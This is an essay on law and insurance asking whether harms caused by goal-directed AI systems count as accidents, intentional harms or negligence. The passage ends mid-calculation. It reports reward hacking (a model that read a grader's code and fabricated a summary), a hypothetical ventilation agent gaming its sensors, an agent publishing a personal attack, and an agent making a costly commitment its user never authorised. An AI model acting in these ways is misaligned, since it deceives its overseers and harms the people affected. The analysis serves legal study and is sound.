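# Whether harms from goal-directed AI systems count as accidents in law and insurance

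## What is an accident in law, and why are goal-directed AI systems a hard case?

In law, an accident is roughly a harmful event that nobody meant to cause and the people concerned did not expect. Several fields of law use the word, each with its own test. Many workers' compensation statutes provide payment for injury "by accident". The standard business liability policy in the United States covers injuries to outsiders that result from an "occurrence", which the policy usually defines as an accident. In negligence and product liability, the word has hardly any formal role, though judges and scholars often use it for harm that nobody intended.

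The word "accident" fits goal-directed AI systems badly. These systems choose actions because they advance an objective, over several steps and with little human direction. The developer, the company that builds and trains the system, chooses the training method, but the objective that training produces can differ from the one the developer had in mind. Such a system can hurt someone by competently doing what training shaped it to do, even though no person intended the harm and no part of the system broke.

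### Three questions inside one word

The classic definition of an accident comes from *Fenton v Thorley*, decided in 1903 by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. Fenton suffered a hernia while straining to turn a stuck wheel on a machine at work. The Court of Appeal refused him compensation under the Workmen's Compensation Act 1897. It saw no accident because nothing had slipped or broken and he had used as much force as he intended. The House of Lords reversed that decision. Lord Macnaghten wrote that "accident" in ordinary speech means "an unlooked-for mishap or an untoward event which is not expected or designed".

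Fenton pushed deliberately and only the rupture was unexpected, so the case stands for the idea that a deliberate act can have an accidental result. Not every statute allows for that. In the South African case *Briesch vs. Geduld Proprietary Mines, Ltd* (1911), counsel argued that the injury itself could be the accident under the English Act, whereas the local Act required an injury "caused by accident", and so a separate mishap beforehand. The English courts read their Act broadly. In *Brintons Ltd v Turvey* (1905), the Lords held that a wool sorter who caught anthrax from infected wool had suffered injury by accident. In 1914 they went further and held, by four votes to three, that the murder of an Irish schoolmaster by his pupils was an accident because he had neither expected nor designed it, although his killers had. The test "not expected or designed" therefore depends on whose perspective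 is used, and this matters a good deal in insurance disputes.

Macnaghten's phrase covers two questions, and everyday use of the word adds another:

- Did anyone intend the harm? The answer depends on what a real person wanted or knew.
- Did anyone expect it? This also concerns a real person's state of mind, but people can expect a harm they do not want.
- Could a reasonable person have foreseen it? Here the real person's thoughts drop out. A court imagines a sensible person in the defendant's position and considers whether that person would have anticipated harm of this general kind.

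A driver looks down at her phone for three seconds and hits a cyclist. She neither intended nor expected to hit him, but any sensible person could have foreseen it, which is why so many places ban using a phone at the wheel. The collision was still an accident, even though it was foreseeable and she was careless. She owes the cyclist damages, and her motor insurer pays them. It would not have been an accident on her side if she had steered at him on purpose. If a hidden flaw had burst her new tyre and caused the collision, it would have been an accident for which she was not to blame.

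So "accident" covers both careless and blameless harm, and calling an event an accident doesn't settle whether anyone was at fault. Tort scholars also use the word this way. For example, Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, contrasts intentional harms with "accidental harms" in an abstract on The ALI Adviser, an Institute website.

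### Intent, negligence, strict liability, defect and insurance

The USC Law Library's *Tort Law Research Guide* defines a tort as a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can obtain a remedy, usually damages. It divides torts into intentional torts, negligence and strict liability.

American courts often look to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, to define intent. In the text reprinted by the casebook publisher CALI, a person intends a consequence if she acts with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to result. The second condition covers someone who bombs a plane for the insurance on its cargo and feels no ill will towards the pilot, but not the driver with the phone, who knows only that she is adding to a risk.

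Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. According to Vasudevan (2023), *Addressing the Liability Gap in AI Accidents*, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct.

Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. A firm that blasts rock may owe a neighbour for a cracked wall even if its crew did everything right. Sellers of products face a version of this rule that applies only if the product had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a claimant generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused her injury, but she need not prove negligence.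 One reason courts have given is that a business can often bear or insure against such a loss better than the person it injures.

Under a liability insurance contract, an insurer agrees, for a premium, to pay damages that the policyholder comes to owe to other people, and usually the cost of the legal defence. Most such claims allege carelessness, so a policy that excluded carelessness would be of little use. Insurers do commonly exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended, though the exact scope of the exclusion depends on the policy's wording.

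### Objectives that nobody chose

Developers train many goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People write the scoring rule, but the system's objective emerges from training. Quite different objectives can produce equally high scores in the situations the developer included, so the system can learn an objective nobody wanted even when the code runs correctly.

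Sometimes the scoring rule is flawed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. It might disable its vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it cannot see through. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and it is common in practice. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model could score highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend. All the leading models they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. In one setting, the model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring code, which checked only the format of the answers,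 and then made up a summary of the missing article.

The same researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Explicit instructions not to exploit the flaw substantially reduced the gaming but did not end it. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the exact rates may not carry over. The direction of the effect matters more here because it links the behaviour to a training method that developers use deliberately.

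An AI system can also learn a wrong objective when the scoring rule is right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it was accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and following the bot worked very well. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the new bot and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. It had never been rewarded for following as such, but in training, following the bot had earned the same score as visiting the spheres in order.

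The general account is short. Suppose two settings of a model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, both perform well on the training data and behave differently on new data. Which of them training produces depends on the built-in tendencies of the learning method and on chance, including the random numbers with which training starts. No human decision picks between them. (Their definition does not require the system to have a desire, or even an internal representation of a goal. It is enough that its behaviour amounts to performing some other task well.)

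This is unlike the failure of a broken part. For comparison, the researchers in the sphere experiment also caused a breakdown by flipping the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing, or moves at random, usually ends that game with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the wrong bot ended far below zero because it skillfully pursued the wrong task. An earlier paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), draws the same contrast between an agent that fails to act usefully and one that keeps its abilities but heads for the wrong place.

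After a fan bearing seizes, a mechanic can identify it as the faulty part and show an investigator how it departs from the manufacturer's drawings. It is probably one bad bearing among thousands of good ones. An investigator can't compare a learned objective with a design in the same way, because nobody designed it. Every copy of the software has the same objective, and the software may pass every test that resembles the training conditions.

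Some legal scholars see a gap in negligence law, which Huberman (2020) describes in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. A learning machine's harmful behaviour may not trace back to a wrongful act by any designer, manufacturer or user, in which case the victim has no remedy in negligence and bears the loss herself. This worry is serious, but it applies only if nobody was careless. People still chose the scoring rule, the tests and the release date, and some of those choices may have been unreasonable even if nobody predicted the particular behaviour.

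### The ventilation agent

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains an AI agent to run the ventilation in office buildings, and a property company, the deployer, uses it in 1,000 of them. The developer in effect instructs the agent to cut energy bills while keeping air-sensor readings in range. The agent learns to switch off the fans between readings. While the fans are off in one building, the air turns bad and poisons a worker.

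The arithmetic behind such a habit can be very simple. Suppose the score for each ten-minute cycle is

score = −(energy used) − (penalty × readings out of range),

and the sensors take one reading, at the end of the cycle. Running the fans throughout uses ten units of energy and gives a clean reading, for a score of −10. Running them only for the last four minutes uses four units and also gives a clean reading, for a score of −4. Once the agent stumbles on the second pattern, training reinforces it. The developer wanted clean air and the rule rewarded clean readings. The difference was invisible in the score because nothing measured the six minutes in between.

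In testing, the engineers had seen the agent use similar tricks to keep the readings in range, but not this one.

This is close to existing practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in which a learning agent helped to run the cooling of two commercial buildings. Its reward was minus the energy the plant consumed over each five-minute step. The agent recommended settings to the existing controllers and handed control back to them when it had no safe action to take. Engineers also write openly about the shortcuts a reward can encourage. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) decided not to reward energy use below the target in their hotel air-conditioning controller, which has so far run only in an advisory mode. With such a reward, they explain in *From Data to Valves*, a closed valve would earn points "while comfort collapses".

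*A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated building with a safeguard against almost exactly the ventilation agent's strategy. The software calculates how much fresh air the occupants need to keep carbon dioxide under 1,000 parts per million, then delivers that amount or the airflow the agent requested, whichever is larger. The agent therefore cannot save energy by shutting off the fan. The safeguard is outside the learned part of the system, so training cannot weaken it.

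Nobody intended the poisoning, and on these facts nobody expected it. It is much harder to say whether a reasonable engineer would have foreseen it, because the answer depends on whether a court describes the risk as "fans off between readings" or as "the agent satisfies the sensors without cleaning the air".

### "Accident" in AI safety research

AI safety researchers adopted the word "accident" for their own purposes. Amodei and colleagues centered their 2016 paper on accidents, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) credits that paper with setting much of the field's early technical agenda. They defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design, and they listed a wrong objective function and a lack of care about the learning process among the causes. This definition does not excuse the designer; if anything, it implies that someone designed the system badly.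 A page later they describe an accident more loosely, as a case where the designer had one task in mind and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The change from "unintended" to "unexpected" does not matter in an engineering paper, but it matters in law, because a company can expect a harm that it does not intend.

By 2019, the prevailing approach divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Misuse risks involve people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, while accident risks involve AI systems behaving in unintended ways. They thought this division left too much out, and gave the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency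 braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Vasudevan describes the same crash as a classification error, in which the brakes did not engage because the car took the pedestrian for an "other object". People call a crash an accident far more readily when it is traced to a malfunction, as in Vasudevan's account, than when it is traced to a decision like the engineers'.

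In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival), the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to the word "accident" itself. He argued that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, even though the risk was obvious and they "should have known better". In his view, failing to predict exactly how the system would go wrong is no excuse. He also rejected the label "misuse", because hardly anyone sets out to cause such a disaster. He thought most people are just somewhat selfish and willing to run some risk for a large personal benefit. He later added that he minded the forced choice between the two words more than either word alone.

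Several readers replied that accidents can be somebody's fault. John Wentworth associated the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA.

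The critics are right about legal usage, as the example of the driver with the phone shows. But Krueger's claim was mostly about what listeners infer from the word "accident", and another commenter gave him some support by noting that road-safety specialists are moving away from the word for much the same reason. Krueger also said that "a known side-effect is not an accident". But tort law treats a known side-effect as intended only when the person knows it is almost certain to happen. Knowingly running a smaller risk may be negligent, or even grossly negligent, but that doesn't make the harm intentional.

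More recently, some researchers have narrowed the word "accident" or dropped it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from both misuse and misalignment, and reserves "misalignment" for AI systems that knowingly act against their developer's intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, drops "accident" as a category and divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm the developer did not intend, and a mistake as a system causing such harm without knowing that its outputs would lead to it. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias picked up in training.

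The poisoned office worker is plainly the victim of an accident in the 2016 sense. In the DeepMind scheme, her case could be misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the ventilation agent "knew" about the air between readings. The classification therefore depends on the machine's state, whereas Macnaghten's definition and the Restatement's were written with only people in mind.

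## Can an AI system's own aims make a harm intentional?

The ventilation agent acted purposefully, switching off the fans because that raised its score. If a human caretaker had done the same to please his boss, a court could ask what he wanted, or what he knew would happen to the people upstairs. Those questions aren't useful for the agent, because it is not a legal person. It has no duties or property, and nobody can sue it. The court instead looks for intent in the people and companies that built and used the agent.

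It is well settled that the law treats AI systems as objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that it does so everywhere it has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, modern law either traces the harm to a person, such as a dog's owner or a car's manufacturer, or treats it as an act of God. Statutes in Idaho and Utah deny AI systems personhood. In England, an expert panel called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also started from the position that AI systems are objects in its draft statement on AI harms, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. When a customer tried to hold Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had promised, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) compares this to the Wizard of Oz telling his visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. The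 tribunal rejected the airline's argument.

Companies have no minds either, but courts regularly find that they acted with intent by looking at the intent of the people who act for them. The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. If the law made the agent a legal person, victims could sue it, but there would be no mind to examine for intent and probably no money to pay damages.

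Because criminal law looks for a human mind behind a harm, it can blame an unexpected person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, recount that after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, whose engineers had disabled the emergency brake. Prosecutors instead charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, expects worse gaps in criminal responsibility when an AI agent hires people for errands that together amount to a crime, because the agent cannot have criminal intent and the people may not know they are contributing to a crime.

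### Purpose and substantial certainty

The developer of the ventilation agent wanted to sell software that cuts energy bills. Poisoning a worker was neither the developer's goal nor a step towards it, so the developer had no purpose to harm. Attributing the agent's own aim to the developer would not change this, because the poisoning was a side effect of pursuing that aim too. The agent's score rose because the fans stopped, and it would have risen just as much if the building had been empty.

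A software maintainer reported a harder case in February 2026. An autonomous coding agent, he said, had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog, and did not review the post. If a person had written the post, a jury would readily infer a purpose to damage the maintainer's reputation. But the operator seems to have wanted only bug fixes and blog posts, so a court that examined his purpose would not find an aim to harm the maintainer. The agent's lack of legal personality matters here because the court must disregard the agent's own aim, which is the most natural candidate for a harmful purpose.

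The Restatement's other test of intent, substantial certainty, depends on what the developer actually knew. The engineers knew from the agent's earlier tricks that it tended to exploit the sensors, but knowing of that risk is far from knowing that somebody would almost certainly breathe poisoned air.

In a different version of the case, a tester notices the fans stopping between readings, measures the air in the fifth minute and finds it dangerous. She tells her managers, who still install the software in the same occupied building because the contract is worth a lot of money. They know that the people inside will breathe dangerous air. If they also know that it will almost certainly injure those people, the harm is intentional, even though the managers hope nobody gets hurt.

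In a real company, this knowledge is likely to be more scattered. Perhaps the tester knows only that the fans stop, an air-quality specialist knows what six minutes without ventilation does to a sealed room, and a salesman knows that one customer has sealed rooms. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's knowledge. That was a criminal case about a bank, and it would be a stretch to conclude that the developer knew an injury was substantially certain when nobody there had put the three facts together. The facts are better evidence of negligence, since a careful company would have connected them.

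### When some harm is certain but the victim is not

Scale makes the certainty test awkward. Suppose that the developer knows the fans-off habit carries a 0.5% chance of poisoning someone in any one building in a year, independently of the others. In a single building, that is a small risk. Across 1,000 buildings, the chance of at least one poisoning is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 0.993.

The developer is then more than 99% sure that someone somewhere will be hurt within the year. On a literal reading of the Restatement, the developer intends that injury.

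Courts usually avoid this conclusion. A comment in the Restatement (Third) recommends applying the certainty test only where the defendant knows that harm will almost certainly reach a particular victim, or someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. Without a limit like this, every large carmaker, railway and drug company would be an intentional wrongdoer, because each can predict from experience that its business will injure people next year. Read literally, the test would also make intent depend on sales. A developer that installed the agent in one building would be at most negligent, but would intend the harm if it installed the same agent in 1,000, even though it had treated each building's occupants in the same way.

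The limit is sensible, but its boundaries are vague. Surely forty workers on one floor are a small class in a localised area and the occupants of 1,000 office buildings are not. The comment gives no number for cases in between, such as the patients of a dozen hospitals. Remote monitoring can also narrow the class of likely victims after release. If the developer receives data from every building and an engineer sees carbon dioxide climbing each afternoon in the same basement, the likely victims are the six people who work there. Leaving the software running in that basement could then count as intending their injury if the engineer knows that injury is almost certain.

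Learned objectives also complicate the arithmetic, because every copy of the agent has the same habits. The 99% figure depends on the buildings being independent, which is roughly true for a carmaker whose customers make their own mistakes. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that training has produced a dangerous habit, and that such a habit would poison someone in 5% of the buildings each year. The risk in each building is still 0.5%, and the average is still five poisonings a year. But the chance of any poisoning is now only about 10%, because nine times out of ten the habit does not exist. A developer that is honestly unsure what its system has learned may therefore lack even the carmaker's statistical certainty, although the habit, if it exists, would cause around fifty poisonings a year.

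### Presumed intent and employers' liability

Several scholars want the law to give more weight to the system's behaviour. The best-known proposal is *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024). They accept that today's AI systems have no intentions in the human sense, but worry that companies will escape liability by using AI for jobs in which an employee's state of mind would matter. They want the law to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask only whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

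Ayres and Balkin's clearest example is defamation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a man's crimes and it invents several. If the man is a public figure, American law normally requires him to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. That test makes no sense for a program, so Ayres and Balkin would ask instead whether the developer took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing.

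The reasonableness standard adds little for the poisoned worker, who can already sue in negligence. But if courts carried the presumption of intent into intentional torts, any foreseeable harm would become intentional, and a self-driving car's careless collision would count as a battery. The professors support ascribed intent with a comment in the older Restatement (Second), but that comment covers only a person who goes ahead knowing that a result is certain or substantially certain. It cannot support a presumption based on foreseeability alone.

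A deeper problem with Ayres and Balkin's reasoning is that liability for what a program does can still deter people from lawful speech. They argue that the law demands proof of a guilty state of mind largely to protect human liberty, because people who fear liability hold back from lawful and valuable acts, and that programs have no liberty to protect. But a program never pays damages, and Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that the real parties are always human. The problem matters a good deal for defamation, their own example, and hardly at all for physical injuries, where negligence is already the usual standard.

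Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object from the opposite direction. They argue that legal intent has never described anyone's actual state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced a contract to sell a farm although the seller said he had signed it as a joke, and courts convict corporations, which have no minds. The law can therefore treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes and attribute it to a human principal, without making the system a legal person. This approach works well for contracts, where courts have long judged intent by outward appearances. It works less well for substantial certainty, because when courts infer knowledge from circumstances, they are still inferring that some person knew something.

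Another route to liability doesn't depend on the company's state of mind. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. It can owe damages for a bouncer's deliberate punch that it never wanted. The same difference between the employer's and the employee's states of mind also complicates insurance cases on employees' deliberate acts. Lior would extend the doctrine to AI, since an AI system has no money of its own and the company behind it can buy insurance, train it better and monitor it. She would treat whoever had the most power to affect the system's actions as the principal, the party in the employer's position. Early in a technology's life that will often be the developer, and later more often the operator. If several companies shared control, each would be liable for the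 whole loss.

Employers are normally not liable for a "frolic", an employee's substantial departure from the job for his own ends. Lior thinks AI systems have no frolics, even when they behave in a misaligned way, since their makers code their purposes into them in advance. That describes learned objectives poorly, because nobody coded the ventilation agent to keep its fans off between readings, or the agent that visited the coloured spheres to follow the other bot. Her conclusion could still stand on her other grounds, since a company can insure against learned habits as well as programmed ones.

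The more serious objection to vicarious liability for AI is that there is no employee who could have committed a wrong. Mukherjee and Chang point out that legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. An employer is ordinarily liable for a wrong that the employee committed, but a machine that owes no duty of care cannot breach one. A court would first need a standard for judging the machine's conduct, perhaps from a statute that compares it with a human's. Until then, "vicarious liability for AI" is mostly strict liability for the company under a more familiar name. That may be good policy, but its defenders should argue for it as strict liability.

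The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement concludes that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. The statement considers vicarious liability, negligence and causation. It covers only non-deliberate harms, according to *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, by the barristers' chambers 5RB. The taskforce also thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable for what it does autonomously, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

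### Using the machine's behaviour as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", a method for examining the choices people made about an AI system. It is more modest than granting the system personhood or treating it like an employee. A court would examine the system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for human intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for care. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use the findings to apportion blame among developers, deployers and users.

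Much of this evidence is common in litigation, such as scoring rules, risk logs and test records. A scoring rule designed to get round copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. One that put user engagement above everything else would point to recklessness or negligence. In the ventilation case, the scoring rule would show that the developer wanted low energy use and clean readings, which helps to rule out poisoning as a purpose. If the agent had logged a prediction of foul air between readings, the developer would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The lack of a minimum airflow would be evidence of poor care.

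The proposal describes a system's goal-directedness as the "encoded, operational will of its human creators". That is accurate for a goal that people wrote down, but not for an objective that emerged in training and that no one wanted, which is the case where courts most need help. In the sphere experiment, the scoring rule was right and the agent still pursued something else. A court that inferred the developer's intent from that agent's behaviour would attribute to the developer an aim the developer had tried to avoid. The court would do better to treat the scoring rule as evidence of what the developer wanted, and the behaviour as evidence of what the developer should have tested for. Similarly, an unread prediction in a log can show what the developer ought to have known, which is enough for negligence but not for substantial certainty.

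The same two scholars, Mukherjee and Chang, had argued weeks earlier in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) that modern systems entangle human and machine contributions so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. For torts, they favoured strict or no-fault schemes over intractable inquiries into causation. If the contributions can't be separated, it is hard to see how a graph could apportion fault through a system. They present operational agency as the doctrinally conservative alternative, and it probably works best where contributions are less entangled than their earlier article supposes.

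Yao starts from the relationship between the user and the system. The framework borrows from Michael Bratman, a philosopher who analyses intentional action in terms of plans, and it sorts each harmful step into one of three kinds:

- In tool use, a person controls the system step by step, and ordinary product law applies.
- In joint planning, a person sets the goal and the system chooses the means, or the system gives advice and a person carries it out.
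- In autonomous drift, the system substitutes an aim that nobody gave it.

Yao illustrates joint planning with a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the goal but not the means. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, for whose methods a client is generally not liable, and would look first to the companies that let the agent make such commitments without asking. In a case of drift, Yao treats the system like an employee on a frolic, which releases the user and leaves the developer strictly liable for a defective design. This contradicts Lior's view that AI systems do not go on frolics, though under both approaches the developer will often pay.

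A court would read the system's log to tell drift from joint planning. It would check whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of stated subgoals or actions connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the system's permissions. It would also check whether the system crossed a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation. An unauthorised step that still served the user's goal counts as joint planning.

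By this rule, the ventilation agent did not drift, because the property company wanted lower bills, switching off fans lowers bills, and the agent had permission to control the fans. A textbook case of misalignment therefore belongs in the same category as the Davos sponsorship, and the developer's liability depends on the safeguards it left out. That result is reasonable, but the log would contribute little to it, because a fan controller's log contains times and switch positions rather than the stated subgoals that a language model's log may contain. The company most likely to be sued also tends to control the log. Yao acknowledges this and would let courts draw adverse conclusions from missing or doctored records. No one has yet tested the framework against the outcomes of real cases.

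### California's AB 316

California has legislated on one part of this dispute. Assembly Member Krell introduced *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in January 2025, and the original version defined AI and barred a single defence. Labour unions were among the bill's supporters, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Senate floor amendments that September clarified which defences and evidence would remain, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code.

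California Civil Code section 1714.46 applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. They may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The definition of AI covers systems that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), so a developer would struggle to argue that a system is exempt because it learned its objective.

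Under the statute, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and may present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. The drafting is slightly odd, because a negligence claimant usually has to prove foreseeability. The section does not create liability or presume intent. A claimant who alleges negligence still has to prove carelessness, and one who alleges an intentional tort still has to prove that a person or company had the intent.

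The ventilation developer therefore could not defend itself in California by arguing that the agent, acting on its own, poisoned the worker. It could argue that a faulty boiler contaminated the air, that the property company had ignored weeks of complaints about headaches, or that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen what the agent had learned to do. The last argument overlaps with much of the defence the statute excludes, because the agent's independence is the main reason its behaviour was hard to predict. The statute contains no test for separating the two.

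## Can a harm be foreseeable when the behaviour was not predicted?

California still lets the ventilation developer argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen what the agent had learned to do. In a negligence case, American courts can consider that argument when deciding whether the developer owed the worker a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was the proximate cause of her injury, meaning close enough to the harm for the law to hold the developer responsible. A judge decides whether there was a duty and a jury usually decides the rest, so a judge who thinks the harm was unforeseeable can end the case before a jury hears it.

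### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Courts have disagreed about where foreseeability belongs in a negligence case since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, and the explosion led to an injury to Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. New York's highest court rejected her claim. Judge Cardozo wrote that people owe a duty of care only to those foreseeably within the zone of danger, and he thought she was outside it. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that foreseeability matters later, when a jury considers whether the injury is too remote from the careless act.

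*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) uses a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi to show that US states still differ on whether foreseeability helps decide if a defendant owed a duty of care. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that decision, and New Mexico and Kentucky did so after the survey. Most states have kept it. Cardi found that courts split almost equally among four versions of the test: whether the harm was foreseeable, whether harm to this particular plaintiff was foreseeable, whether the risk was foreseeable, and "foreseeability" without further detail. Most courts examine the facts of the individual case. Only a handful consistently ask a general question, such as whether the defendant's kind of conduct creates a risk of injury.

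The poisoned worker would easily pass Cardozo's test, since the agent controlled the air in the room where she was sitting. She would have more trouble in a state like New York, where Abungu says judges look closely at the facts. There the developer could argue at the outset that nobody could have anticipated this particular failure. Kentucky's courts abandoned that approach in 2013 largely because judges had been dismissing too many claims under it.

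When deciding breach, the jury considers how likely an injury would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand, how serious it might have been, and what the defendant could have done about it. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

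The actual injury matters again when courts assess proximate cause. According to Abungu, a claim can fail at this stage if the type of injury was unforeseeable, the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, or the victim was outside the zone of risk. The ventilation developer would presumably rely on the second ground. But the cases Abungu cites for the last two grounds suggest how forgiving courts can be to claimants. In one, a collision derailed a railway engine, which careered around a circular track and injured a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The courts held that both injuries were foreseeable.

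### The level of description

Whether the worker's poisoning was foreseeable depends mostly on how a court describes the risk. The engineers had seen similar tricks in testing, so they could foresee that the agent would find harmful shortcuts, but they may have had no reason to foresee that it would cut the fans between readings. Both descriptions are accurate, so each side's lawyers will choose the one that helps their case.

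Older cases show that a defendant can benefit when a court defines narrowly what had to be foreseeable. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway negligently derailed a tank car and spilled gasoline into a street, where it caught fire and exploded. The court held that the railway would be liable if a man had ignited the gasoline carelessly while lighting his cigar, but not if he had done so on purpose. The railway could surely have foreseen that spilled gasoline might catch fire. It would escape liability for a deliberate fire only because the court also considered how the gasoline was ignited.

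Modern courts more often choose the broader description. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. Boiling liquid there set a worker on fire. New York's highest court held that the "precise manner of the event need not be anticipated" and let a jury decide whether the accident was a foreseeable result of failing to secure the site. It was enough that a car might come through a weak barrier and hurt somebody. By the same reasoning, the ventilation developer need not have predicted the fan pattern if it could have predicted that the agent would game the sensors and leave people breathing bad air.

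A description can also be too broad. Every company knows that its software might do something harmful someday. If that were enough, every injury would be foreseeable and the requirement would exclude nothing. Such a broad description also gives an engineer no guidance on which precaution to take. One sensible approach is to require a description specific enough to identify a useful precaution. For example, a minimum airflow that the agent cannot override protects people against any shortcut that leaves a building with too little air, including shortcuts no engineer has thought of. An engineer can see why that safeguard is needed without predicting which shortcut the agent will find.

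### The Hand formula for one building

A well-known formula for breach makes this more exact. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. A defendant who omits the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the useful comparison is

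B < (P before − P after) × L.

Suppose that a minimum airflow costs $1,000 a year in one building, mostly for electricity. It cuts the yearly chance of an injury from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, and an injury would cost $2 million. The safeguard then saves

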